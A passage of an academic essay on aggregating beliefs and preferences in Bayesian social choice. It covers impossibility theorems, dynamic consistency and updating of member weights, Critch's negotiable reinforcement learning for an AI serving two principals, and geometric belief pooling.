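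A natural proposal is to give each member's worst outcome the value 0 and her best outcome the value 1. Sprumont tests this on two patients with different diseases. For each disease there may be no treatment (worth 0 to the patient), a good one (1/2) or an excellent one (1). Society is then indifferent between a good treatment for the first disease alone and a good treatment for the second alone. If researchers discover that an excellent treatment for the second disease is impossible, a good treatment becomes the second patient's best possible outcome. Its value on her scale rises from 1/2 to 1, and society now prefers to treat her, although neither patient's feelings about the two original options have changed. Sprumont thinks this need not be morally wrong, but it makes society's choice depend on the best possible outcome for each person, which is often hard to identify. His own rule multiplies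 expected utilities instead of adding them and uses only the worst outcome for each person. But because multiplication isn't linear, the preferences of a society that follows this rule don't satisfy P2.

### Ann and Bob

Suppose a society has two members and can award one grant. Outcome a is a grant for Ann, b is a grant for Bob, and o is no grant at all. Each of them gives a utility of 1 to receiving the grant and 0 to anything else. Ann thinks state s has a probability of 0.8, Bob thinks it has a probability of 0.3, and the only other state is t. With both weights equal to 1, each outcome contributes the following to society's total:

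| Outcome | In state s | In state t | For sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| o | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Society is indifferent between giving the grant to Ann for sure and giving it to Bob for sure. But the act "a if s, b if t" gives each person the grant in the state that he or she considers more likely, so Ann's expected utility is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.7, for a total of 1.5. If they tossed a fair coin for the grant, each would have an expected utility of only 0.5.

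Three outcomes and two states give nine acts, few enough to check P2 directly. The rows show the outcome in s, and the columns show the outcome in t.

| | a in t | b in t | o in t |
|---|---|---|---|
| a in s | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| b in s | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| o in s | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |

The first row exceeds the second by 0.5 in every column, and the second exceeds the third by 0.3. So whatever happens in t, society prefers a to b in s, and b to o. The columns also differ by constant amounts, so whatever happens in s, society prefers b to a in t, and a to o. This is what P2 requires. The example has too few states and outcomes for the derivation above, but that derivation is needed only to show that no other rule meets the conditions. A weighted sum of expected utilities satisfies P2 however few acts there are, because the part that two acts share adds the same amount to both.

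Society also satisfies the case-by-case rule D2. Compared with a for sure, "a if s, b if t" is just as good given s and better given t, and it is better overall, as D2 requires. But society violates P3, because it prefers a to b given s and b to a given t.

### Why this society has no determinate probability

To find out how likely this society considers s, we would have to split each value in the first table into a probability and a utility. The 0.8 for a in s, for example, would have to be society's probability for s times its utility for a in that state. But as Mongin notes, we can divide the values in each state by any positive probability we like and treat what remains as the utilities. Here are three of the possible splits:

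| Probability of s | a in s | a in t | b in s | b in t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.67 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |

If we multiply each utility by the probability of its state, all three rows give the original values, so they produce the same ranking of all nine acts. We therefore can't use society's preferences to choose between the rows.

Savage avoided this problem for a single person by requiring her utility for each outcome to be the same in every state, which leaves only one possible split. In this example, no split meets that requirement. Ann's probability of 0.8 gives a the same utility in both states but not b, while Bob's probability of 0.3 does so for b but not a. With any other probability, including the average of the two, both utilities differ between the states.

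We might try to find society's probability by asking further questions. Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed asking a person how she would rank acts if she had certain given probabilities. Her ranking of outcomes within each state should stay the same, because only the probabilities have changed. Her answers would reveal her utilities, which we could combine with her real preferences to work out her real probabilities.

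Suppose we ask Ann, Bob and society to imagine that s and t are equally likely. Ann now values a at 0.5 in each state, and Bob values b at 0.5 in each state. If society again respects unanimity, it must use fixed weights, so the ratio between its values for a and b must be the same in both states. But the ratio between its real values is 8 to 3 in s and 2 to 7 in t. Society would therefore have to change how it ranks lotteries between a, b and o in at least one state, which the method forbids.

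Mongin proved this more generally. If the members' utilities are diverse enough in every possible state, society can satisfy strong Pareto in both its real and its hypothetical rankings only if the members assign the same probabilities. He also doubted that the question makes sense, because a person may not know what it would mean to state her preferences using probabilities that aren't her own.

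Even a single person's probabilities can be hard to interpret. Sprumont recalls an example that Savage and the game theorist Robert Aumann discussed, about a man whose wife is gravely ill. He may think it very likely that she will die, yet care little about what he receives if she does, because he would not enjoy life without her. Anyone who assumed that his utilities were the same in every state would conclude that he considers her death unlikely. The weighted sum avoids this mistake because it uses only the product of probability and utility in each state, which is the same however we divide it between the two.

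Mongin nevertheless rejected this way of reconciling society with its members. If we accept it, he wrote, "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox," where Bayesianism is the view that a rational chooser acts on her own probabilities. Mongin and Pivato agree that a number we could replace with almost any other cannot count as society's belief. But they admit that requiring the same utilities in every state may be too strict. For example, if the greenhouse effect had nearly destroyed life on earth, a planner might stop caring how income was distributed.

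But that defence doesn't apply to Ann and Bob. A grant does Ann no more good in s than in t. It counts for more in s only because she thinks s is likely, so society's "utilities" depend on its members' beliefs.

How much this matters depends on what society needs the ranking for. Mongin describes an insurer who asks a panel of experts which version of a new policy to sell, but doesn't know how to elicit their probabilities. Once the insurer has chosen a scale and a weight for each expert, the weighted sum ranks every version, satisfies P2 and never overrides a preference that all the experts share. But it cannot give the insurer a single probability of a claim to publish. So P2 alone is compatible with respecting members who hold different beliefs, as long as society doesn't need probabilities of its own.

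## Why disagreement about probabilities keeps society from having a belief of its own

A society that maximised SEU would have a probability for every event and would satisfy P2, P3 and P4. The weighted sum that Ann and Bob's society uses violates P3. Chambers and Hayashi showed that P3 and P4 are each incompatible with strong Pareto, even for a rule that gives up P2. An example with two people and one grant shows why.

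### Betting for different prizes

Suppose society must bet on s or on t. The prize may be a grant for Ann (a) or a grant for Bob (b), and nobody gets a grant if society loses the bet.

| Bet | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| a if s, o if t | 0.8 | 0 |
| o if s, a if t | 0.2 | 0 |
| b if s, o if t | 0 | 0.3 |
| o if s, b if t | 0 | 0.7 |

If the prize is a, Ann prefers to bet on s and Bob is indifferent, so by strong Pareto society bets on s. If the prize is b, Ann is indifferent and Bob prefers to bet on t, so society bets on t. Strong Pareto also makes society prefer each grant to no grant, so a and b both count as prizes. P4 requires that the choice of event not depend on the prize, but here it does. Society's bets imply that s is more likely than t when the grant is for Ann, and less likely when it is for Bob.

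Ann and Bob disagree about which state is more likely, but a much smaller disagreement would have the same effect. Suppose Ann's probability for s were 0.8 and Bob's were 0.7, so that both would rather bet on s than on t. We add a wheel of fortune that both expect to win with probability 0.75. Ann would rather bet on s than on the wheel, while Bob would rather bet on the wheel. So society bets on s if the prize is a and on the wheel if it is b. A finer wheel would give the same result for probabilities of 0.8 and 0.79.

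### Swapping the grants

For P3, the relevant acts are "a if s, b if t" and its reverse, "b if s, a if t". The first gives Ann 0.8 and Bob 0.7, and the second gives them 0.2 and 0.3. Both strictly prefer the first, so society must too.

Now suppose society is indifferent between a and b. By P3, replacing b with a in either state alone makes no difference to society, so "a if s, b if t" and "b if s, a if t" are each as good as b for sure. Society must therefore be indifferent between the two acts, although both its members prefer the first.

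If society prefers a to b, we can shrink Ann's grant until society finds it as good as b. Such a grant exists if grants can be of any size and society's ranking is continuous, because society prefers b to no grant by strong Pareto. If the smaller grant is worth v to Ann, her expected value is 0.8v from the first act and 0.2v from its reverse, and the same contradiction follows. If society prefers b to a, we shrink Bob's grant instead.

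Without continuity, society could satisfy P3 by following Ann whenever she has a preference and consulting Bob only to break her ties. It would satisfy strong Pareto and rank a above b, and b above o, in both states. No grant for Ann would be exactly as good as a grant for Bob, because the smallest gain to her would outweigh any gain to him. But this society would still violate P4. It would bet on s when the prize is a, but when the prize is b, Ann is indifferent, so Bob would decide and society would bet on t.

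Neither argument uses P2, the axiom that most authors call the sure-thing principle, so giving it up would not help a society that kept P3 or P4. Mongin and Pivato list several later theorems that reach the same conclusion with statewise dominance in place of the sure-thing principle. Few theories of choice give up statewise dominance, and even the pension fund that violated P2 satisfied it.

### Larger societies

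For more members, it is easiest to start from the weighted sum. Society's value for outcome x in state s is

λ₁p₁(s)·u₁(x) + λ₂p₂(s)·u₂(x) + … + λₙpₙ(s)·uₙ(x).

This is itself a weighted sum of the members' utilities, in which member i has the weight λᵢpᵢ(s). Her influence in a state is greater the more likely she considers it. P3 requires society to rank outcomes in the same way in every non-null state. Suppose that outcomes include lotteries, and that for each member there are two outcomes between which only she has a preference. Two weighted sums then rank all outcomes alike only if the weights in one are a common multiple of the weights in the other. So for any two non-null states s and t there must be a number k such that, for every member,

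λᵢpᵢ(s) = k·λᵢpᵢ(t).

If λᵢ is positive, we can cancel it, which leaves pᵢ(s)/pᵢ(t) = k. Every member with a positive weight must therefore assign the same odds to s against t. Since this holds for every pair of states, these members must have the same probabilities. If no two members have the same probabilities, only one of them can have a positive weight.

For Ann and Bob, the weights are 0.8λ₁ and 0.3λ₂ in s, and 0.2λ₁ and 0.7λ₂ in t. The weights in s are proportional to those in t only if 0.56λ₁λ₂ = 0.06λ₁λ₂, so either Ann or Bob must have zero weight.

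### Dictatorship or contradiction

Economists found the conflict long before they traced it to P3 and P4. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, looked for a procedure that a group could use whatever its members believed and wanted. They assumed that the group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on their utilities. When all members have the same probabilities, the group must adopt them. The group must also maximise expected utility, and it must never choose an option if another would be better for some members and worse for none. They proved that only dictatorial rules for beliefs meet these conditions, under which the group always takes its probabilities from the same member. Mongin and Pivato note that the proof also uses a version of Kenneth Arrow's "independence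 of irrelevant alternatives", by which society's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

The river wall example shows what goes wrong with such procedures. By their own probabilities, the wall is worth 5.2 to the shopkeeper and 1 to the haulier. Suppose the council could instead cut taxes, which would be worth 5.5 to the shopkeeper and 1.2 to the haulier whatever the weather. Both prefer the tax cut. But a council that first adds up their utilities in each state values the wall at 10 in wet winters and 7 in dry ones, and the tax cut at 6.7 in both. It will therefore build the wall whatever probability it assigns to a wet winter. Adopting one person's probability could change the decision only if the council also gave that person's utilities more weight. For any other fixed pair of positive weights, we can rescale the utilities to get the same conflict.

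In 1989 the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved an impossibility theorem for two people whose acts yield lotteries. If the two have different probabilities and different utilities, no expected-utility ranking can be a compromise between them, because the only ones that satisfy weak Pareto are the two people's own. The theorem does not assume that the group handles beliefs and values separately.

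Mongin extended this in 1995 to Savage's framework and to any number of members. Like the three statisticians, he considered one fixed list of preferences, whereas Hylland and Zeckhauser wanted a procedure that would work for every list. His result therefore applies even to a society that tailors its rule to the members it happens to have. The algebra is short. Society's utility for an outcome must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with weights a₁, …, aₙ, and its value for each outcome in each state must be a sum with the same weights. If we give some outcome the value zero on every scale and write p₀ for society's probability, the two conditions together imply that

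a₁[p₀(s) − p₁(s)]·u₁(x) + … + aₙ[p₀(s) − pₙ(s)]·uₙ(x) = 0

for every state s and outcome x. If the members' utility functions are independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant, the terms cannot cancel each other. Each must be zero, so every member either has no weight or has society's probabilities. There is a mirror image for beliefs. If no member's probabilities are a combination of the others', every member with any weight must have society's tastes or exactly the opposite ones.

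Whether this is a dictatorship or an outright contradiction depends on the form of the Pareto principle. Take two members who differ in both beliefs and tastes:

| Condition on society | What an SEU-maximising society can do |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | copy one member's ranking, or reverse it completely |
| Weak Pareto | copy one member's ranking |
| Strong Pareto | nothing |

Copying Ann's preferences violates strong Pareto. When the prize is b, Ann is indifferent between betting on s and betting on t, so society would be indifferent too. But Bob prefers one of the bets, so strong Pareto requires society to prefer it as well.

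If the two members differ only in their tastes or only in their probabilities, the conflict disappears. When they share probabilities, society adopts those and adds up their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. When they share tastes, society keeps those and uses a weighted average of their probabilities. A stranger exception arises when their tastes are exactly opposite. Suppose their probabilities for some state are 0.5 and 0.3, and society gives the first person three times the weight of the second. Society then ranks acts as if it had the first person's tastes and a probability of 0.6, which is higher than either person's.

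With three or more members, society can sometimes respect everyone even though they all disagree about probabilities. Suppose Carl joins Ann and Bob. He is pleased if Ann gets the grant and annoyed if Bob does.

| | Probability of s | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of o | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bob | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Carl | 0.2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
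| Society | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | |

The weighted sum for a is 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 2 in state s and 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 2 in state t. For b, it is 0.5 in each state. Society therefore ranks acts as if it considered the two states equally likely and valued a at 4 and b at 1. Society satisfies strong Pareto because all three weights are positive, and it maximises SEU using a probability that no member holds.

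Mongin found that such solutions may exist when the members' utilities or probabilities are not independent. Carl's utilities are Ann's minus Bob's, so the terms in the equation can cancel. But this depends on having so few outcomes. If Carl could receive the grant himself, and only he cared about that, the weighted sum for this outcome would be 0.4 in s and 1.6 in t. Society would then prefer to bet on t when the prize is Carl's grant but be indifferent between the two bets when it is Ann's or Bob's, which would violate P4. Since the three utility functions would be independent, no other positive weights would let society maximise SEU. The exception is unlikely to help a real society, because most people care about something that no one else does.

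### Letting utilities vary with the state

All these theorems require society's utility for an outcome to be the same in every state. Without this requirement, any weighted sum with positive weights works, but society's probabilities remain undetermined unless we add a method such as Karni, Schmeidler and Vind's, which uses hypothetical rankings. In *Shared Preferences and State-dependent Utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2012, first published in 1991) applied a version of this method to two people. They found that a continuum of compromises exists when the probabilities are undetermined, but that in general no compromise is possible once the method determines them.

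For larger groups, Mongin found that the full conflict returns if the members' utilities are independent in every state, and a weaker form returns if they are independent only in the states of some event D. If society respects unanimity in both its real and hypothetical rankings, its relative probabilities for the states in D must be those of a single member. Under strong Pareto, all the members who consider D possible must agree on these relative probabilities. For example, if D consists of fair and excellent weather, they must agree on how likely the weather is to be excellent, given that it is one of the two. The theorem places no such restriction on states outside D.

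A matching result holds for tastes. Suppose each member's tastes are the same in fair weather as in excellent weather, and no member's relative probabilities for the states in D are a combination of the others'. Under strong Pareto, the members must then have the same tastes in those states. Mongin pointed out that the two assumptions are hard to satisfy together, because it is more plausible that tastes stay the same across a small event, but a small event has fewer states about which people can disagree.

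He also gave an example in which three experts avoid both results. Each expert rules out a different one of three states and considers the other two equally likely. With suitable utilities, society can satisfy Pareto indifference in both rankings while giving each state a probability of one third. Its beliefs and tastes then differ from those of every expert. As with Carl, there are only three outcomes, so the experts' utilities cannot be independent in any state.

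Mongin concluded that state-dependent utility probably makes some difference to the problem without solving it. This seems right, but his case depends on a method that others distrust. The economist Jacques Drèze objected that it relies on what people say they would prefer, which he thought unreliable in principle. Drèze's own approach lets people influence which state occurs, and Mongin considered this a more radical departure from standard Bayesian assumptions. Baccelli argues in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019) that the problem can be solved even for someone who cannot influence events. If so, a society whose utilities vary with the state may have determinate beliefs. But those beliefs would still have to be compatible with strong Pareto, and the results for Karni, Schmeidler and Vind's method give some reason to doubt this.

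A deeper objection is that even one person's choices do not determine her probabilities without an assumption about her utilities, as the man with the gravely ill wife illustrates. In *State-dependent utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016, first published in 1990) trace some of the different but equivalent descriptions of a person's preferences to different choices of which acts to treat as constant. Suppose a miller considers wet and dry years equally likely and values a dollar equally in either. A bushel of wheat sells for $4 in a wet year and $8 in a dry one, so she would pay $2 for a bushel delivered only if the year is wet and $4 for one delivered only if it is dry. If we assumed that a bushel was worth the same to her in every year, we would conclude that she considered a dry year twice as likely as a wet one. That assumption fits her choices as well as the true one, that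 a dollar is worth the same to her in every year.

Mongin conceded that choosing a constant utility function is "to some extent question-begging." Ann's probability of 0.8 for s depends on assuming that the grant is worth the same to her in both states. We can make that assumption about Ann, but not about society. This difference matters, but it is smaller than the difference between a person who has beliefs and a society that has none.

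Another way to try to save P3 is to treat "a grant for Ann in s" and "a grant for Ann in t" as different outcomes, as with the swimming pool in hot and cold years. Each outcome can then occur in only one state, so there is nothing for P3 to compare across states. We also can no longer find out which of two events society considers more likely by offering the same prize on each. Mongin and Pivato reject this move because the relevant theorems, including their own statement of the impossibility, need a rich enough domain.

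Mongin based his case for a determinate belief on the example of an insurer who consults a panel of experts. The insurer is a person like the experts, so it seems natural to hold him to the same standard of rationality. This argument is less convincing for an electorate, which nobody expects to have a single mind. For the insurer, Mongin had a "highly qualified" preference for keeping the beliefs and limiting the Pareto principle to judgments about outcomes. The insurer would then have to find out each expert's probabilities and utilities separately.

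## How such a society must revise its preferences when it learns something

A person who learns something revises her probabilities. Ann and Bob's society has no probabilities, but because it satisfies P2 it already has a ranking of acts for each event it might learn about. As with the businessman's preference given a Democratic win, society prefers f to g given an event E if, before anyone knows whether E has occurred, it prefers "f on E, h elsewhere" to "g on E, h elsewhere", whatever h is. The obvious proposal is that society should adopt this ranking as its actual one once it learns E. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, treats this as part of what makes a group rational.

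A society that revises its preferences this way is dynamically consistent, so learning something never makes it abandon a plan it considered best. Suppose it chose plan f, then learned E and preferred to switch to g. By the definition, it must already have preferred "g on E, f elsewhere" to f, so f was not the best plan available.

For someone who maximises SEU, revising this way means following Bayes' rule. She keeps her utilities, drops the states outside E, and divides the probability of each remaining state by p(E).

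### How the weights change

When we apply the definition to the weighted sum, everything outside E cancels. Member i then contributes λᵢ times the sum of pᵢ(s)·uᵢ(f(s)) over the states in E. Since pᵢ(s) equals pᵢ(E) times her revised probability for s, society's value for f given E is

λ₁p₁(E)·EU₁(f given E) + … + λₙpₙ(E)·EUₙ(f given E).

So each member updates her own beliefs by Bayes' rule, and society multiplies her weight by the probability she had given to E, which gives more influence to those who thought E more likely. Suppose Ann and Bob start with equal weights. If they learn s, the weights become 0.8 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob. If they learn t, they become 0.2 and 0.7. When everyone had given E the same probability, learning it doesn't change their relative weights.

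Once Ann and Bob know that s is true, they now disagree only about who should get the grant. Someone who met them only then would have no reason to count Ann's interests more than Bob's. The unequal weights come entirely from their earlier beliefs.

Economists usually assume that a rational chooser ignores the past except as a source of information. Hayashi (2015), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, calls this "the principle of being forward-looking" and argues that it suits groups badly, even if it suits individuals. People with different beliefs want plans like "a if s, b if t". A society that respects this wish and sticks to its plans has to remember what each person expected.

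### The cost of starting afresh

Suppose society resets the weights to be equal whenever it learns something. Let b+ be a larger grant for Bob, worth 1.1 to him and nothing to Ann. In state s, society must choose between a and b+. When it plans ahead, a in s is worth 0.8 and b+ in s is worth 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.33, so it plans to choose a. But after learning s and resetting the weights, it values a at 1 and b+ at 1.1, so it switches to b+.

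So far, Bob seems to gain at Ann's expense. Now suppose that in state t society must choose between b and a+, a larger grant for Ann worth 1.1 to her. It plans to choose b, but after a reset it switches to a+.

| | Grant in s | Grant in t | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society keeps to its plan | a | b | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Society resets the weights | b+ | a+ | 0.22 | 0.33 |

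If Ann and Bob can foresee the reset, both will want to prevent it. They would even accept grants worth half as much (0.4 to Ann and 0.35 to Bob in expectation) in return for a guarantee that society would keep to its plan.

Equal treatment can therefore hold at the beginning without holding later. Hayashi reaches the same conclusion about anonymity, the condition that it should not matter which member receives which future utilities. But it is unclear why the beginning should be special. Hayashi imagines someone with a cake who plans to eat a double portion today and equal portions on every later day, and who sticks to the plan. The plan is consistent but absurd, because whatever makes today special ought to make tomorrow special when it comes. Hayashi therefore requires that the form of society's ranking stay the same after each piece of news, though the particular weights may change. The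 weighted sum meets this requirement as long as every member considered the news possible, since it is still a weighted sum with positive weights afterwards, but a rule that the weights must be equal does not meet it.

### A machine that serves two people

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) derived the same shifting weights while studying how two parties with different beliefs might share control of an AI system. The parties, or "principals", choose in advance a policy that specifies what the system will do after every possible series of observations. Critch calls a policy Pareto optimal if there is no other policy that both principals consider better.

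The theorem states that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative, such that after any series of observations the machine chooses the action that maximises

w₁·P₁(observations)·EU₁ + w₂·P₂(observations)·EU₂.

Here P₁(observations) is the probability that the first principal would have assigned to the machine's observations, given its actions so far. EU₁ is her current expected utility from the action if the machine follows the policy afterwards.

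The proof starts from the fact that the machine can choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex shape, with no dents in its boundary. Each Pareto-optimal policy lies on the outer edge of this shape, so it maximises some weighted sum of the two expected utilities, with weights w₁ and w₂. We can then imagine that a hidden coin flip, with probabilities w₁ and w₂, has picked one person, whose beliefs describe the world and whose utilities count. Maximising the weighted sum is the same as maximising expected utility in this imaginary world. As the machine makes observations, Bayes' rule updates the probability that the coin landed on each side.

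This argument does not assume that the machine's owners satisfy P2 as a group. A society that ranked plans by the product of its members' expected utilities would violate P2, but its favourite plan would still lie on the edge, so the members' weights would shift in the same way as the society carried it out.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, whereas an even split gives each 20. A robot that kept fixed weights on their current expected utilities could not do this, because the colour would not affect its calculation. Critch checked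 every pair of weights, including those that produce ties, and found that at least one of the two would always expect 20 or less.

The policy is in effect a bet whose size depends on how far Alice and Bob disagree. If they start with equal weights, the robot gives Alice the whole red cake only if her weight is by then more than twice Bob's. If Alice were 60% sure the cake was red and Bob were 60% sure it was green, the robot would split it whatever its colour.

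Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and ran it on a grid representing a frozen lake. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move fails with probability 0.2. In a run where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. The second principal's beliefs gave eight straight successes a probability of only about 0.17, so her weight had fallen about sixfold relative to the first principal's. In a run where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first principal's weight immediately dropped to zero.

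### Whether the members would accept this

Before they learn anything, Ann and Bob have good reason to accept shifting weights, because any plan without them may leave both worse off by their own estimates. Afterwards, one of them will usually regret having agreed. Desai and colleagues estimated how the losing principal would see her prospects during each run by simulating the agent's future behaviour 100 times from every point on its path. The second principal remained optimistic until the agent turned towards goal 1, when her expectations fell sharply. The first principal lost hope after the failed move. Desai and colleagues warn that a principal who expects to lose may be tempted to stop cooperating. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Critch and Russell make the same point about contracts in general. Stating the implicit bets openly might help people with different beliefs reach a deal,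 but only if they are willing to honour it once the bets are settled.

The members must also report their beliefs honestly, and Critch acknowledges that they may have reasons not to. Suppose Alice pretends to think red and green equally likely. With equal starting weights, the robot still gives her the whole cake if it looks red, since her reported 0.5 is more than twice Bob's 0.1. If it looks green, the robot splits the cake, since Bob's 0.9 is less than twice her 0.5. Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 by her real beliefs, instead of 27. Bob expects 18, which is less than the 20 he would get from an even split.

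Critch assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice knew that Bob had seen evidence she had not, she should revise her own beliefs before betting against him, and she might give up some weight in return for his information. The theorem also does not determine the starting weights. A machine that serves only one principal is Pareto optimal too, but the other principal would be unlikely to agree to it if she could get her own machine.

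It is harder to say whether the arrangement is fair. In its favour, Bob willingly gave up influence in s in exchange for influence in t, which he considered more likely. But being right about the facts doesn't give Ann a better claim to the grant. Critch concedes that mixing "is" and "ought" in this way is often considered a mistake, but argues that the principals must accept it or miss out on a policy they would both prefer.

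The effect can also become extreme. Suppose Ann and Bob observe ten independent trials, and in each one Ann gives s a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.3. If s occurs eight times and t twice, Ann's weight becomes about 209 times Bob's, and society practically ignores what Bob wants from then on. A member who considered an event impossible has no influence after it occurs, whatever her initial weight and however badly she needs help.

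Hayashi uses Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper to show why neither answer is comfortable. Each starts with two units of food in summer. The ant saves one and the grasshopper eats both. If society splits the remaining unit equally in winter, the grasshopper ends up with 2.5 units and the ant with 1.5, which no one would have called fair in summer. But enforcing the summer's plan amounts to saying, "Grasshopper, you should die. Why? Because we decided that before." Hayashi thinks society needs a justification it can still give in winter. For two people who signed a contract, the bet itself may be justification enough. It is a much weaker justification when a planner made the bet on citizens' behalf, since they may never have heard of it.

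### Averaging beliefs does not avoid the problem

A society could instead give its members influence over values that doesn't depend on how well they predict. In *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), Brandl defends a rule that does this by averaging members' probabilities and adding up their utilities on a common scale. The society then has beliefs of its own, but averaging probabilities, also called linear pooling, conflicts with Bayes' rule.

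For example, a society might have two members, A and B, and face three possible states. It gives their beliefs equal weight, and everyone then learns that the third state is false.

| | First state | Second state | Third state | First state, once the third is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.667 or 0.625 |

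Bayes' rule requires society to update its average probabilities, which makes its probability for the first state 0.4/0.6 = 0.667. A policy of averaging whatever the members currently believe requires society to average their updated probabilities instead, which gives 0.625.

The two answers differ because A gave the news a probability of 0.8 and B gave it only 0.4. Society would have to give A twice as much weight as B to reach 0.667 by averaging the updated probabilities, since (2 × 0.75 + 0.5)/3 = 0.667. So the weights must change here too, though now they apply only to beliefs. If both members had given the news the same probability, the two answers would be the same.

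Society cannot work out the right weights from current opinions alone. Suppose A had started with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. After the news she would hold the same opinions as in the table, but the updated average would be 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. Dietrich notes that even if the weights may depend on members' current opinions, society will still violate Bayes' rule unless it takes its beliefs from a single member.

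A society that re-averages after each piece of news can also lose money whichever state occurs. At the start, it would pay $666.67 for a ticket that is worth $1,000 in the first state and nothing in the second, with a full refund in the third. It would also accept a side bet that loses $25 if the third state occurs and wins $16.67 if it doesn't, because its average probabilities for these outcomes are 0.4 and 0.6. If the third state occurs, the society gets its refund and loses $25 on the side bet. If the society learns that the third state won't occur, it now values the ticket at $625 and sells it back at that price, losing $41.67. It wins $16.67 on the side bet, so its net loss is also $25.

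One could keep averaging the members' beliefs but change how the members learn. Under a rule called imaging, the probability of a state that has been ruled out moves to whichever remaining state is most similar to it. If the second state is most similar to the third, A's probability for the first state stays at 0.6 and B's at 0.2, so the average stays at 0.4 whether we average before or after they learn. But the members then no longer follow Bayes' rule, so each may abandon her own plans when she learns something.

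### Geometric pooling

Dietrich solves this by multiplying probabilities instead of adding them. For each state, we raise each member's probability to the power of her weight and multiply the results, then rescale the products so that they sum to 1 across states. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. With two equally weighted members, the product for state s is the square root of p_A(s)·p_B(s).

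In the example, society's initial probabilities are about 0.388, 0.224 and 0.388. Once it learns that the third state is false, its probability for the first becomes 0.634, whether it updates its own beliefs or pools the members' updated ones. The two methods agree because geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the members' odds. A considers the first state three times as likely as the second and B considers them equally likely, so society's odds are √(3 × 1), or about 1.73 to 1. Ruling out the third state changes none of these odds.

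*Groupthink* (2015), by the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell and colleagues, had already applied this test to group beliefs, as Dietrich (2016) recounts in *A theory of Bayesian groups*. The 2021 theorem extends it to preferences. It concerns rules that produce a group's SEU ranking from its members' SEU rankings, whatever the members believe, as long as they all consider at least one state possible. The members' utilities stay fixed, and there are at least three states. The theorem requires three things of the rule:

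- When everyone learns an event, the group's new ranking is its old ranking given that event.
- If all members have the same probabilities and are indifferent between two acts, so is the group.
- Small changes in the members' preferences never cause a jump in the group's.

The only rules that satisfy all three combine utilities by a weighted sum and beliefs by geometric pooling. To see why beliefs must combine this way, suppose the group learns that one of two states is true. By the first condition, its odds between them can depend only on the members' odds between the same two states. Odds also multiply. If one state is twice as likely as a second, and the second is three times as likely as a third, the first is six times as likely as the third. The function that turns the members' odds into the group's must preserve such products, and the only continuous functions that do so are products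 of powers. This argument needs three states, and with only two, as in Ann and Bob's case, ordinary averaging also works because any informative news identifies the true state.

Dietrich illustrates the difference with two gentlemen who are considering a duel. The first is fairly sure that he is stronger. The second doesn't mind dying and thinks he probably has the better weapon. They then learn that the second man's weapon is not the better one. The table shows the expected utility of fighting, compared with 0 for not fighting.

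| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Second gentleman | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Group that averages beliefs | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Group that pools beliefs geometrically | −0.74 | 0.01 |

If the averaging group had updated its original beliefs by Bayes' rule, fighting would have been worth about 0.08, so it should have changed its mind. The geometric group does change its mind, as it would have planned to. But both groups initially reject a duel that both gentlemen want, so neither satisfies ex ante Pareto. The weighted sum would satisfy it, but the society would then have no beliefs, and each person's influence over its values would depend on their past predictions. In Dietrich's society, that influence doesn't change when people learn something.

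Geometric pooling also has an advantage when only one person has learned something. If A alone discovers that the third state is false, her probability for it becomes zero, and so does the group's, as long as her beliefs have positive weight. Averaging would leave the group's probability at 0.3. But geometric pooling is dangerous if A is wrong, because her mistaken certainty alone rules out the state for everyone.

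A more familiar objection is that geometric pooling depends on how finely we divide the states. If we merge the second and third states in the example, society's probability for the first falls from 0.388 to 0.380, though neither member has changed her mind about it. The average of the members' probabilities would stay at 0.4. Dietrich replies that an ideally rational group would use a single, maximally detailed set of states, so the problem would not arise. Real groups cannot do this, but Dietrich doubts that averaging would give them stable probabilities either, because people who become aware of new possibilities tend to revise their opinions about the old ones.

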